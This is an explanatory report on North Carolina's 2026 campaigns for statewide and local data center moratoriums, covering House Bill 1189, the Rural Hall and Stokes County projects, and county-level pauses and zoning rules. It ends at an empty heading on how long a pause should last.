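# The call for a statewide data center moratorium in North Carolina

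## What was asked for in October 2026, and by whom

In October 2026, four North Carolina groups asked state lawmakers to pass a two-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers, the very large computing sites that companies now build mainly for artificial intelligence. A moratorium temporarily bars officials from accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. The groups were Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, No Data Center Rural Hall and the Carolina Federation. Moody (2026) reported the demand on 13 October for WFDD, a public radio station in Winston-Salem, in *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*. An earlier bill to this effect, House Bill 1189, never got past the House Rules Committee, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.

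Three days later, Laissle (2026) reported in *Guilford County delays data center moratorium* that commissioners in Guilford County, next to Forsyth County and Winston-Salem, were delaying their own moratorium. Residents had argued that the proposed six months was too short.

Yadkin Riverkeeper, which works to protect the Yadkin River, objects to new power plants as much as to data centers. Eastman explained why in *The Fight Against Power Plants and Data Centers* in July 2026. Local governments had rezoned land, or been asked to, for at least three proposed data centers in the river's watershed, at Statesville, Rural Hall and Salisbury. Duke Energy, the Charlotte-based utility, wants to build two gas-fired plants on the river, and Eastman argues that the company recruits data centers to justify them. The plants would draw about 600,000 gallons a day, return 400,000 and lose the rest to evaporation.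 The returned water would probably be warmer than the river, which could lengthen the season of harmful algal blooms downstream in High Rock Lake.

The plants would evaporate little of the river's water. In *When AI Comes to Town*, a set of slides for campaigners from the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, Masri (2026) gave the river's flow at one gauge as 989 cubic feet per second in June 2026, about half the flow a year earlier. That is roughly 640 million gallons a day, of which the plants would evaporate about 0.03 percent. This small share doesn't resolve the concern about heat, and Eastman's figures exclude any water the data centers themselves would use.

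No Data Center Rural Hall is named for a small town in Forsyth County and the fight there over a single proposed campus. The other two groups have wider aims. Piedmont Environmental Alliance is an environmental nonprofit in Winston-Salem. The Carolina Federation is a political organization with local affiliates and a long-term goal of a "governing progressive majority" in the state. It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may lobby freely and take some part in elections. It also tries to organize across the rural-urban divide, and data centers suit that purpose because both rural counties and large cities have adopted pauses.

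### Data centers, megawatts and moratoriums

A data center houses computers that store and process digital data. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a range from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility. Data centers of all sizes use much the same equipment. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, cooling equipment removes that heat (often with water), and backup generators supply power if the grid fails. Most complaints about data centers concern one of these parts.

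No single threshold defines a hyperscale data center. The Rockefeller Institute's policy brief *Updates on the Cloud* uses a minimum of 5,000 servers. Lawmakers have preferred to set thresholds by electricity use. Maine's legislature chose 20 megawatts in a moratorium bill that the governor vetoed in April 2026. North Carolina's House Bill 1189 would start at 100 megawatts, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)* (2026).

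By Masri's account, a data center planned for east Greensboro would open at 20 megawatts and might grow to between 100 and 300, so a 100-megawatt rule could miss the first phase and cover the later ones. Masri's list of tactical challenges for the campaign includes "Define data centers!"

A megawatt measures the rate of electricity use. A site that draws 100 megawatts for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours of energy. The megawatt figure given for a project is usually the most it can draw, so its actual use tends to be lower.

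Campaigners and newspapers often convert megawatts into homes, but the conversions are unreliable. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reporting on a campus in Georgia, estimated about 750 homes per megawatt. Masri's slides equate a 250-megawatt site with about 82,000 homes, or 328 per megawatt, and a 212-megawatt site with 152,428 homes, or 719 per megawatt. Comparing projects in megawatts is safer.

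By that measure, the new proposals are large for North Carolina. Masri counted at least 3,388 megawatts across the state's planned and proposed sites, not including ten proposals that had disclosed no figure. The sites with a known figure averaged 212 megawatts each. Two campuses already under way in Charlotte, of 400 and 300 megawatts, would each be bigger than any data center now in the state, according to Public Radio East's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026).

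Those two campuses also show the limits of a moratorium. Charlotte's council adopted one on 8 June 2026, and the City of Charlotte told residents that it would not halt approved projects or undo rezonings already adopted. A moratorium applies to future and pending applications, while data centers already in operation keep running. During the moratorium, officials are supposed to study the matter and write rules. When it ends, applications resume under whatever rules they have written. A ban has no end date. Some of the North Carolina campaigns have asked for a ban, and at least one has called what it wants both a ban and a moratorium.

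### The Rural Hall proposal

Rural Hall lies just north of Winston-Salem. WFAE's *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center* (2026) reported that the Drox Group, a Charlotte developer, asked Forsyth County to rezone 129 acres across from the town hall for a hyperscale campus. The developer called it Project Iron Spur. Baxtel's *Drox*, an entry in an industry directory, puts the cost at $3 billion and describes four two-story buildings, each 78 feet tall, with a Duke Energy substation and rows of diesel backup generators. Data Center Map's *Drox Group Rural Hall Campus* gives the same number of buildings and the same combined floor area, 1.3 million square feet. The first phase was due in 2028, with expansions through 2033. Masri's slides list the campus at 250 megawatts, a figure from the campaign rather than the developer.

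An early residents' petition, *Oppose the Proposed Data Center Rezoning in Rural Hall, NC*, drew more than 2,100 signatures. It objected to converting farmland to light industry and to noise and light at all hours. In April the town council voted unanimously against the rezoning, but the decision belonged to the county. In *Residents applaud Rural Hall council’s stance against proposed data center*, Laissle quoted Mayor Terry Bennett telling residents that the town had no zoning ordinance and so could not impose a moratorium.

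Laissle (2026) reported in *Rural Hall drops opposition to proposed data center* that the town council had dropped its opposition to the project by 23 June. The developer had promised in writing that Rural Hall could annex the site and collect tax on it if the project went ahead, according to WFAE's *Proposed Rural Hall data center up for public hearing Thursday* (2026). The joint planning board of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County, which had recommended denial on 11 June before an overflow crowd, did not change its position. In late July the planning director was still warning that a project of this "scale and intensity" could significantly harm people living nearby. Drox's side argued that the design would address many of the concerns.

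On 30 July the county commissioners rejected the rezoning 5–2. WFAE's *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal* (2026) attributes much of the result to public opposition, including more than 400 emails over six months. Commissioner Gray Wilson did not think the board should "cram it down everybody's throat." The commissioners said they did not oppose data centers in general but needed to decide where to put them.

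The project that gave No Data Center Rural Hall its name had already been rejected when the group joined the October call. The group may have kept going because other data centers could still come to Forsyth County. Drox needed a rezoning vote because its land wasn't zoned for a data center. Montgomery (2026), in *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*, reported in September that many other nonresidential districts in the county already allow data centers by right. A developer who buys there doesn't need commissioners to approve a rezoning. At the end of September, a proposal for a temporary countywide halt failed after the county attorney raised the prospect of legal challenges, according to Laissle (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*. Less than two weeks later, the four groups took their demand to the state.

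### The other statewide campaigns

Others had sought statewide action before October 2026. In March, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, a coalition founded in 1998 and led by people of color, held a two-day meeting in Greensboro to plan a statewide strategy. Will Atwater of North Carolina Health News reported that more than 60 members of nonprofits and community groups attended and agreed to work toward a statewide ban on hyperscale data centers and cryptocurrency mining. But Rania Masri, who led the meeting, also wrote of needing "a pause" until the state had "the necessary guard rails," which sounds like a moratorium.

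Others at the meeting broadly agreed on the direction but asked for different things. Belinda Joyner, an organizer from Northampton County, thought one year was far too short and asked for "five or 10." Steph Gans of Clean Water for North Carolina spoke of making sure that any data center that is built is fair to its neighbors.

In May, Democrats in the state House called for action by the state, as NCLCV's *Calls for a Pause on Data Center Construction* recounts (NCLCV is the North Carolina League of Conservation Voters). By June the Environmental Justice Network was recommending moratoriums of 12 to 32 months, and Masri's slides include a timetable for the longer term:

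- months 1 to 6: study the likely effects
- months 6 to 12: draft rules
- months 12 to 18: hold public workshops and revise the draft
- months 18 to 24: officials examine the data and make a recommendation
- months 24 to 32: hold hearings and adopt the final rules

On that schedule, a two-year moratorium would expire just as the formal hearings began. The schedule also helps explain why Guilford residents thought six months was too short, though a single county revising one ordinance may not need every step.

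The next demand came on 18 June, when more than 520 organizations sent Congress a letter asking for a nationwide moratorium on approving and building new hyperscale data centers. According to NCEJN (2026), the Environmental Justice Network's own announcement, 25 North Carolina groups were part of the effort. Taken literally, a halt to construction goes further than a halt to approvals because it could stop projects that already have permits. In December 2025, more than 230 groups had signed a call for a national pause, as Public Radio East's *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction* (2025) reported. The number of signers had more than doubled in about six months. Local pauses in North Carolina had increased faster, from at least four in March by Atwater's count to 20 in June by the network's count.

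A petition to the General Assembly, the most sweeping of the state campaigns, followed before the end of the month. BizFayetteville's *Hundreds call on NC General Assembly* (2026) lists its three demands: repeal the state's tax incentives for data centers, stop Duke Energy from raising rates to pay for more of them, and ban new data center construction statewide. The ban, as worded, has no end date or size threshold, so it would cover a small server building as well as a 400-megawatt campus. The petition's supporters cited jobs as well as utility bills and water. One of them, a lab technician in Fayetteville, said the fight against data centers and the struggle for workers' rights were the same.

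NC WARN, a Durham nonprofit that has campaigned against Duke Energy for decades, appealed to Governor Josh Stein instead of lawmakers. In June it began calling on him to impose a moratorium and to stop Duke from recruiting data centers to the state. On 1 October it demanded all records of the help that the governor's office and the Commerce Department had given with that recruiting. The same month it opened a petition asking Stein to use his "authority and political power" for a two-year moratorium. The four groups wanted a moratorium of the same length from lawmakers, but NC WARN's version would also freeze "current data center development," which seems to include projects already under way.

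In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting hyperscale data centers for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

On 28 October, the Haw River Assembly, another river protection group, held an event in Pittsboro to ask Stein for a statewide moratorium as well. The chair of the Chatham County commissioners, Amanda Robertson, was among the speakers. Taylor (2026), in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, reported the organizers' claim that Chatham was now the sixth county to call for one, after Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham and Buncombe. They appear to have been counting events like their own rather than votes by county boards, since Forsyth's commissioners had just declined to pause data centers even within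 the county.

NC WARN took its case to a wider audience with a 30-second video advertisement, which Heilman (2026) announced on 10 November in *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development*. The advertisement features Stein's 2025 remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's plan for a data center in Richmond County, one of the six counties on the Chatham organizers' list.

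## The case for a two-year statewide pause

Supporters of a statewide pause point out that local officials decide where a data center may go, but its electricity comes from a grid that serves much of the state. Connecting a new data center to the grid in one city can raise bills for every customer in the utility's service region, according to *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. On this view, even if Forsyth County turned away the Rural Hall campus, county residents could still help pay for power plants that serve a campus in Charlotte.

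The proposed sites at Statesville, Rural Hall and Salisbury are in three counties but share the Yadkin River watershed. Officials in Statesville have no say over a site in Salisbury, and neither place can limit the total amount of water the sites take from the river.

One of the institute's examples is a halt, lasting until July 2025, on new data center connections to the grid of AEP Ohio, an electric utility. That pause covered the utility's territory, and the argument about bills supports using that boundary rather than a state border. Duke Energy also serves parts of South Carolina, so a data center there could still affect bills in North Carolina. A statewide pause would still match the grid better than a hundred county decisions.

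Supporters also doubt that small governments can judge projects of this size. Laissle reported that Rural Hall, for example, has no planning department. Many rural counties have shrinking tax receipts and aging infrastructure, and North Carolina Health News (2026) described the pressure on their officials to accept deals that look lucrative. A board in that position would have to assess noise studies, cooling designs and power forecasts that come largely from the developer.

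Some rural counties are still trying to study data centers themselves. In July, Surry County's commissioners unanimously extended a 60-day pause to two years, according to WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* (2026). The extension requires them to appoint a steering committee, and the county attorney suggested that its members visit a data center and talk to power providers and environmental officials. Surry's choice supports the two-year length and shows that a rural county can organize its own inquiry, but if every county did so, they would all be asking the same power companies and agencies much the same questions.

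A county's pause can also leave out the towns within it. Yadkin County adopted a two-year moratorium in August, and on the same day an AI infrastructure company, WhiteFiber, announced plans to buy warehouses in the town of Yadkinville and convert them into data centers. The county's pause covers only unincorporated areas, which are outside any town. An executive at a WhiteFiber subsidiary said this was part of the site's appeal, according to WFAE's *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* (2026). A state law could cover both towns and unincorporated areas.

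The remaining argument is for studying data centers before approving more of them. In NC WARN's petition to Governor Josh Stein, *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina*, Leadem (2026) argues that data centers are spreading faster than anyone can study their effects on climate, people and the environment. Officials can still approve a project after a two-year pause, but if they approve it now, they may be unable to reverse the decision, and the power plants that serve it could run for decades. Charlotte's two approved campuses are an example of this risk.

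Some of those commitments predate any pause. Regulators have already approved new gas plants to supply data centers, according to *Many States Are Moving to Regulate Data Centers*, an article from the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group. A moratorium wouldn't cancel those plants.

The argument also depends on delay doing little harm, which isn't true everywhere. Representative Ray Jeffers, a Democrat from Person County, told fellow lawmakers that his county wants a data center and had been working on a deal with Microsoft, News From The States reported. If a halt sent Microsoft elsewhere for good, Person County couldn't undo that either. The case for a statewide pause is stronger when a project burdens people who had no vote on it than when a county wants the project and would bear most of the burden itself.

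### Where supporters differ

The four groups want lawmakers to impose the pause, while NC WARN and the Chatham County speakers want Governor Stein to do it. An executive order could come faster than a statute, if Stein has the power to issue one. New York's governor issued an order in July instead of signing a broader bill, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. But a statute can also fund a study and change the tax code, both of which the campaigns want. NC WARN's petition asks Stein to stop all state tax incentives for data centers, and he has asked the legislature to change or repeal them.

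The October demand and Leadem's petition also differ in which data centers they would stop. The demand was limited to hyperscale sites. The petition would halt the development and approval of "any and all new and proposed data centers," with no minimum size. This avoids arguments over size thresholds, but it would also stop small facilities that put little strain on the power grid or rivers.

Supporters differ most over what should happen when the two years end. About 50 people protested before Charlotte's public hearing in May with signs calling for a "ban," WFDD reported, although the council was considering a pause of only 150 days. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports a moratorium, sees House Bill 1189 as a sign that residents want "no harm" rather than "less harm." People who hold that view have little need for a study. Their presence in the campaign could make it harder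 to win over lawmakers who would accept a pause to gather facts but suspect it would become permanent.

House Bill 1189 would give the study to a research body at the University of North Carolina. The Center for Progressive Reform calls the university "pro-AI" and would prefer research led by communities and environmental justice groups. Developers would presumably object to that.

### House Bill 1189

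The bill's short title is the Datacenter Transparency Act. Its three primary sponsors were Republicans Donnie Loftis of Gaston County and Bill Ward of Camden County, and Democrat Pricey Harrison of Guilford County. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, compared five data center bills from the 2026 session and found that only this one had sponsors from both parties. However, most sponsors were Democrats. LegiScan's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026) lists 12 Democrats and 3 Republicans in total.

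The North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026) would cover a facility "designed to have a load of 100 megawatts or more" whose primary purpose is to store, manage and process digital data. The facility includes its cooling, security, power distribution and backup generation.

If developers proposed sites of 20, 99 and 250 megawatts, the bill would stop only the largest, because the other two are below its 100-megawatt threshold. This assumes that the 99-megawatt figure includes cooling equipment. If it covers only the servers, cooling would probably push that site past the threshold.

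The word "designed" matters for sites that grow in stages. A campus that opens at 20 megawatts with plans for 300 would seem to fall under the moratorium from the start, but a developer who submitted plans for only the first 20 might avoid it. The bill also does not provide for adding neighboring sites together, so a developer seeking 198 megawatts could try to propose two separate 99-megawatt facilities. A competing proposal, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Data Center Amendments*, does address facilities on "contiguous or adjacent sites."

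The four groups asked for a halt to "hyperscale" data centers, but the bill's 100-megawatt threshold could exempt some of the sites they meant. Older hyperscale data centers typically connected at 20 to 50 megawatts, while utilities now receive requests for AI campuses of 300 to 1,000 megawatts, according to Central Pines Regional Council (2026), an association of local governments in the Raleigh-Durham area. The bill would therefore stop the new AI campuses but allow many sites that the industry used to call hyperscale. Three other bills from the same session set lower thresholds of 20, 40 and 50 megawatts.

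The bill would bar state agencies and local governments from issuing any permit, certification or approval "for the siting of a datacenter." It names the Department of Environmental Quality and the Utilities Commission among the agencies. Developers could still submit applications, and officials could presumably still review them, so a line of projects might be waiting when the moratorium ended.

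The bill does not define "siting." A rezoning clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an air permit for backup generators does when the campus already has its zoning. In the Forsyth County districts that allow data centers by right, the moratorium would work only if it also covered building permits or state environmental permits. The bill also has no clause on pending applications, so a project with some of its approvals on the moratorium's first day might have been stalled, or its developer might have gone to court.

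The moratorium would have run from 1 August 2026 to 1 August 2028. The four groups made their demand in October, more than ten weeks after that start date.

**The study.** The bill would assign the research to the North Carolina Collaboratory, a body at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and give it $200,000. The Collaboratory would examine:

- demand on the electric grid, the need to expand it and the rates that other customers pay, working with the Utilities Commission and its Public Staff, who represent customers
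- water supplies, wastewater plants, and air quality and noise within three miles of a data center, working with the Department of Environmental Quality
- property values within three miles of a proposed data center, working with the state's associations of cities and counties

The Collaboratory could add topics that aren't on the list, such as greenhouse gas emissions. It would also have to look at the effects of data centers in other states. That requirement is important because none of the largest campuses is operating in North Carolina yet, so local measurements of noise or water use would come from smaller sites. And $200,000 is not much for a study this broad.

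The report would be due on 1 December 2027, leaving lawmakers eight months to read it, agree on rules and pass them before the moratorium ended. The bill would not require them to do so. If they failed to agree, permits would resume on 1 August 2028 under the old rules.

North Carolina exempts many data center purchases from sales tax. The bill would keep these exemptions but add a condition, although WSOC-TV reported that it would eliminate them. From July 2027, a data center would need a new certificate each year to keep the exemptions. To get one, it would have to disclose its owner, location, number of employees, average wage, and spending on electricity and water, along with any local incentives it had received. Existing data centers would also have to supply five years of the same information by 1 December 2026, which the Commerce Department would use to estimate how much revenue the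 state had given up.

These reporting provisions use a separate definition of a data center, taken from existing tax law, so smaller sites not covered by the moratorium could still have to report. Lawmakers could pass them without the moratorium. Much of the argument over jobs and taxes depends on the figures that sites would report, which would be equally useful to opponents and supporters of a pause.

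The House never voted on the bill. Its history lists two actions, a first reading and a referral to the House Rules Committee, both on 5 May (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). The committee, which then had a Republican majority, never advanced it.

### Polls and ballot measures

The Center for Progressive Reform cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities. It doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size, and it cites no poll of North Carolinians. The national poll is good evidence that people don't want data centers near them, but it doesn't measure how many want a two-year statewide halt, which is the question before the General Assembly. Someone could oppose a data center nearby but accept one two counties away, and someone else might welcome a local project but still want the state to write rules first.

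On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and none was a vote on the North Carolina proposal. The results probably overstate general opposition, because campaigners tend to put such questions on the ballot in places where many people are already angry.

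### The prospects for a bill in 2027

House Bill 1189 expires when the 2025–26 session ends. Republican leaders planned to bring lawmakers back for a lame-duck session after the November election, and The Paper, a news outlet, described such a session as possibly the last chance to act on data centers this term. The bill under discussion was Senate Bill 730, which would regulate large data centers without halting them and had stalled in the Senate after passing the House 69–44. The moratorium bill was much further from passage because it hadn't left its first committee. Supporters will need a new bill with new dates in 2027, and none of the three primary sponsors appears to have promised one.

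The legislature that would receive it will look very different. Democrats won control of the House for the first time since 2010, according to Moore's *North Carolina Democrats pull off stunning House takeover* (2026). From January they will have 71 seats to the Republicans' 48, with one unaffiliated member, according to The Charlotte Focal's *North Carolina Democrats Capture House Majority, Ending 16 Years of GOP Control* (2026). Republicans kept the Senate 26–24. One more Democratic win would have tied the chamber, and the Republican in District 24 won by only 227 votes in the official count, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest* (2026).

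*North Carolina demands a new direction* (2026), an account of the election by the advocacy group Carolina Forward, attributes the result to disapproval of President Trump, the war in Iran, high prices and corruption, so it would be a stretch to read the result as a judgment on data centers.

Democrats will now run the House committees, including the one where House Bill 1189 died. That makes a hearing more likely, but the party has put most of its effort on data centers into a different bill, House Bill 1063, which would make large data centers obtain a state certificate, disclose their energy and water needs, and cover more of their own costs. It had 35 sponsors, all Democrats, which NCLCV took as a sign of broad agreement among House Democrats. One sponsor, Representative Lindsey Prather of Buncombe County, said when the bill was introduced that companies can build data centers in North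 Carolina if they pay their own way. That argument supports rules rather than a pause, although a lawmaker could support both.

The Senate is the harder obstacle. Even if all 24 Democratic senators backed a moratorium, it would need Republican votes, and the chamber has so far declined to pass even House Republicans' milder bill. A Republican sponsor like Loftis would help win those votes. But Democrats gained a House seat in his home county of Gaston, and it is unclear from Moore's report whether he was the Republican who lost it.

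## The case for deciding county by county, and Guilford's delay

Counties and cities can pause data centers without waiting for the state Senate, and many already have. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network counted 20 local pauses in June. At least seven more governments have adopted one: Davie, Yadkin, Alamance and Durham counties, Greensboro, Cary, and Raleigh. Raleigh's six-month pause runs until 6 April 2027, according to Laissle's list. If the network's count was complete, the total is about 27.

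Fewer than that are probably in force. Kings Mountain's pause, for example, was due to end on 25 August. Counts also differ in what they include. *North Carolina Moratoria*, an online list from the spring, includes an expired 2023 Madison County measure aimed at cryptocurrency mining and an indefinite prohibition in Clay County, which isn't a moratorium.

One argument for leaving the decision to local boards is that they already control land use. They rezone land, write the rules for each district and answer to the people who would live next to the site. Davie County's commissioners unanimously approved a one-year pause in July, after nearly two hours of public comment. Commissioner Mark Jones said that Davie, one of the state's smallest counties, didn't need a 600-acre industrial campus of any kind, "whether they're making widgets" or running servers, as Laissle reported. A county board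 is well placed to make that judgment about its own county.

Fayetteville, by contrast, declined to adopt a moratorium. Its mayor, a steady supporter of data center investment, told Cardinal & Pine that the city is in the only urban county in Tier 1, the state's label for its most economically distressed counties. He cited low wages, a small tax base and high unemployment, and added that Wake, Guilford and Mecklenburg counties already have data centers. Some residents disagree, and protesters have regularly attended the city's meetings. A two-year statewide moratorium would take the decision away from Fayetteville and from Person County, which hopes for a deal with Microsoft.

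Water supplies differ too. Durham County was under drought restrictions this summer, with one reservoir more than twelve feet below normal and the city buying water from Cary, according to Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*. A town on a large river might easily supply a cooling system that Durham could not.

The case for a short local pause is that it gives a board time to write rules before anyone applies. Many boards had no rules for data centers. In a June table of local pauses, the City of Charlotte (2026) recorded that Durham, Brevard, Kings Mountain, Wendell and Gates County lacked a definition of a data center before adopting their pauses. Without a definition, planning staff have to use whatever category seems closest, which is often a warehouse. The Urban Land Institute, a real estate research group whose advice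 Central Pines Regional Council passes on to its members, recommends that governments set zoning categories and standards before a developer applies instead of negotiating them afterward.

A county can pause development for this purpose without opposing data centers. Surry County had no applications pending when it adopted its first moratorium in June. The county attorney told commissioners that the measure didn't mean "data centers should never be allowed," according to WFAE's *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium* (2026). The chair of Orange County's commissioners described the pause there as time to study the effects and hear from residents, Public Radio East (2026) reported.

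The UNC School of Government, which advises local officials, points out that courts have long accepted temporary moratoriums as a planning tool, but that they can significantly affect individual landowners while they last. A farmer with a buyer lined up may lose the sale. That is one reason to keep local pauses short, but Guilford County's commissioners faced the opposite complaint.

### Guilford County's delay

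In October, Guilford's commissioners put off their six-month pause after residents called it too short, Laissle reported. News coverage up to early December shows no later vote, so the outcome is unknown.

A Guilford pause, like Yadkin County's, would normally have left the county's two large cities, Greensboro and High Point, to decide for themselves. The people who asked for the delay wanted a longer pause, but the delay left the county with no pause for the time being.

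Whether six months was too short depends partly on how much work remained. Guilford's planning staff had already drafted data center rules, which the county's planning board took up for comment on 8 July, according to Guilford County's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026). The draft would define data centers in the county's development ordinance and allow them in corporate park, light industrial and heavy industrial districts. Staff counted 238 properties in those districts.

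A developer on any of them would need a special use permit and would have to meet these standards:

- buildings at least 100 feet from any lot line, and 500 feet from a line shared with homes or residential zoning
- buildings at least 1,000 feet from schools, daycare centers and group care facilities
- noise of no more than 60 decibels at the lot line at all times, certified by an acoustical engineer
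- a dense planted screen, with a fence, wall or berm at least six feet high, next to homes
- public water and sewer connections only, with an approval letter from each provider

The water and sewer rule may limit where data centers go more than the other rules do. Many rural properties in Guilford rely on wells and septic tanks, so a developer there would first have to persuade a utility to extend its lines. The setbacks would also rule out small sites. A square lot with homes on every side would have to be larger than about 23 acres to fit any building at least 500 feet from each line. A large tract could meet the setbacks easily, so they would push developers toward the large campuses that residents fear most.

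The draft does not limit electricity or water use, or regulate the type of cooling. Six months looks like enough time to finish and adopt the draft staff had written, but it looks short for adding standards on cooling, generators or power, which staff would have to research from the beginning.

The approval process a county chooses also matters. In North Carolina, a board considering a special use permit hears evidence and decides whether the project meets the ordinance's standards. It can't refuse a project that meets them just because neighbors object. In Guilford, an appointed planning board makes that decision. According to Randolph Hub, neighboring Randolph County added a last-minute provision requiring conditional zoning for every data center, with a hearing before the elected commissioners, regardless of the land's current zoning. Conditional zoning is a legislative decision, so the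 commissioners have much more freedom to refuse a project.

Guilford's staff also compared their draft with the rules in six other places, and the comparison casts some doubt on the claim that local rules reflect local conditions. Greensboro and High Point treat data centers as warehouses and allow them by right in their industrial districts, with no special limits on noise or distance. Buncombe County sets its noise limit at 55 decibels, five lower than Guilford's. Pitt and Madison counties require a quarter mile (1,320 feet) between a data center's equipment and any church, school or home.

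A family in Pitt County would therefore get more than twice the distance that Guilford's draft would give a family next to a light industrial district, and no obvious difference between the two counties explains the gap. But Edgecombe County's distances, noise limit and fence requirement match Guilford's draft almost exactly, and Pitt's rules closely resemble Madison's. The counties seem to be copying from one another, which is sensible for small planning departments but suggests that much of this work could be done once for the whole state.

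### What nearby governments decided

Guilford's neighbors reached a wide range of answers within about five months. The dates below are all in 2026.

| Government | Date | Vote | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilford County | October | Delayed | Six months proposed | Data center development |
| Greensboro | Hearing 17 August | Adopted; extension proposed in December | 120 days proposed; six more months under consideration | Above 10 MW; extension would cover all data centers |
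| Alamance County | 17 August | 5–0 | One year | Unincorporated areas |
| Surry County | June, then July | Unanimous for the extension | 60 days, then two years | Data center development |
| Yadkin County | August | Adopted | Two years | Unincorporated areas |
| Davie County | July | Unanimous | One year | Data center development |
| Durham County | 24 August | 4–1 | Nine months | New sites and expansions above 100,000 square feet |
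| Stokes County | 13 July | Rejected | Six months proposed | Data center development |
| Davidson County | October | Rejected; stricter rules adopted | None | None |

Three of these governments, Greensboro, Alamance and Yadkin, held their hearings on the same day (Diaz, 2026, *Greensboro, Alamance and Yadkin to consider data center moratoriums*).

Alamance County is the fullest example of how a board chooses the length of a moratorium. The county had no data center proposals in its rural areas. In July, most of its commissioners were "favorably disposed to new data centers" but wanted time to write guidelines, according to The Alamance News' *Commissioners appear willing to consider data center moratorium*. The county attorney, Rik Stevens, drafted a six-month moratorium. At the hearing, speakers asked for one to two years, a commissioner suggested one year, and the board adopted a one-year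 moratorium that night, according to The Alamance News' *Commissioners decide*.

Stevens then lengthened the timetable to match. By day 120 the county must catalog its existing rules and identify the gaps. By day 180 it must consult agencies and departments about electricity, water, roads, emergency response, noise and stormwater. By day 240 planning staff must bring recommendations to the commissioners, who will have about four months to act before the moratorium expires on 17 August 2027. Stevens told the commissioners that the moratorium was "not a pause for the sake of taking a pause" and warned that using it as an indirect ban could bring lawsuits. Commissioner Pam Thompson said she would prefer to keep data centers out for good, while her colleagues said they wanted to control them.

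Greensboro took a narrower approach. WFAE's *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers* reports that its council proposed a 120-day pause for facilities with a power demand above 10 megawatts. Council Member Crystal Black called this a "balanced solution" because it would protect residents without halting the city's growth. If the council adopted the pause on the night of the hearing, it would end on 15 December. On 2 December, *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium* (Moody, 2026) reported a proposal to apply the pause to all data centers and extend it by six months, for a total of about ten months.

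Durham County's commissioners heard from more than 60 people before voting 4–1 for a data center pause, according to the county's record of the meeting. The pause lasts until May 2027, when the city of Durham's also ends. ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026) reports that residents returned in September to object to the exemption for smaller sites, which they said could still do significant harm.

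Davidson and Randolph counties both adopted rules without a pause. Davidson's commissioners were split over a pause at their meeting on 28 September and agreed to revisit it (Ford, 2026, *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium*). A month later, after hours of debate and a heated comment period, they rejected the pause and adopted stricter data center rules (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). Randolph now requires closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and a noise study, in addition to the guaranteed hearing.

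These two counties are the best evidence that a board can regulate data centers without halting them first. But they took a risk, because a developer who had applied while the rules were still in draft could probably have insisted on the older, looser ones. A pause removes that risk and has few drawbacks in a county like Alamance or Surry where nobody has applied. It is a much more serious step in a county with a live proposal, as in the next case.

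### Project Delta in Stokes County

Stokes County lies between Surry and Rockingham counties, just north of Forsyth. On 12 January 2026 its commissioners voted 3–2 to rezone 1,845 acres near the town of Walnut Cove for a data center complex called Project Delta. The site is more than 14 times the size of the one in Rural Hall.

The planning board had recommended denial. Opponents had gathered more than 3,200 signatures, according to the *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC*. The petition objects that the county's land use plan designated the area for conservation. It also describes the land as a burial ground of the Saura, a Native American people, and faults the county for approving the project without an archaeological survey. The developer may well dispute these claims.

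A lawsuit over public notice followed. Before a county rezones land, it has to publish notice of the hearing and mail notice to nearby owners so that the people affected can attend. The rezoning ended up void, which put the land back under its old zoning. This didn't settle whether a data center belonged there, and the developer could request rezoning again.

In July the Stokes planning board voted 6–1 to recommend a six-month moratorium that could have delayed Project Delta, according to Laissle (2026) in *Stokes planning board backs pause on data center development*. Diaz (2026) reported in *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* that the commissioners rejected the recommendation the following Monday.

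Since then, Stokes appears to have had no valid rezoning for Project Delta and no pause that would prevent a new one. To get a new rezoning, the developer would need another hearing, this time with proper notice, and another vote by the board that had approved the project once and then declined to delay it.

Stokes County complicates the case for local decisions. Its elected board overruled its own planning board twice, and residents who objected to the January vote obtained a remedy in court. Supporters of local control could fairly reply that the commissioners are accountable at the next election, and that counties free to decide must be free to approve a project. But a 1,845-acre site would also affect people in Forsyth and Rockingham counties, who have no vote in Stokes.

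### How long a pause should last

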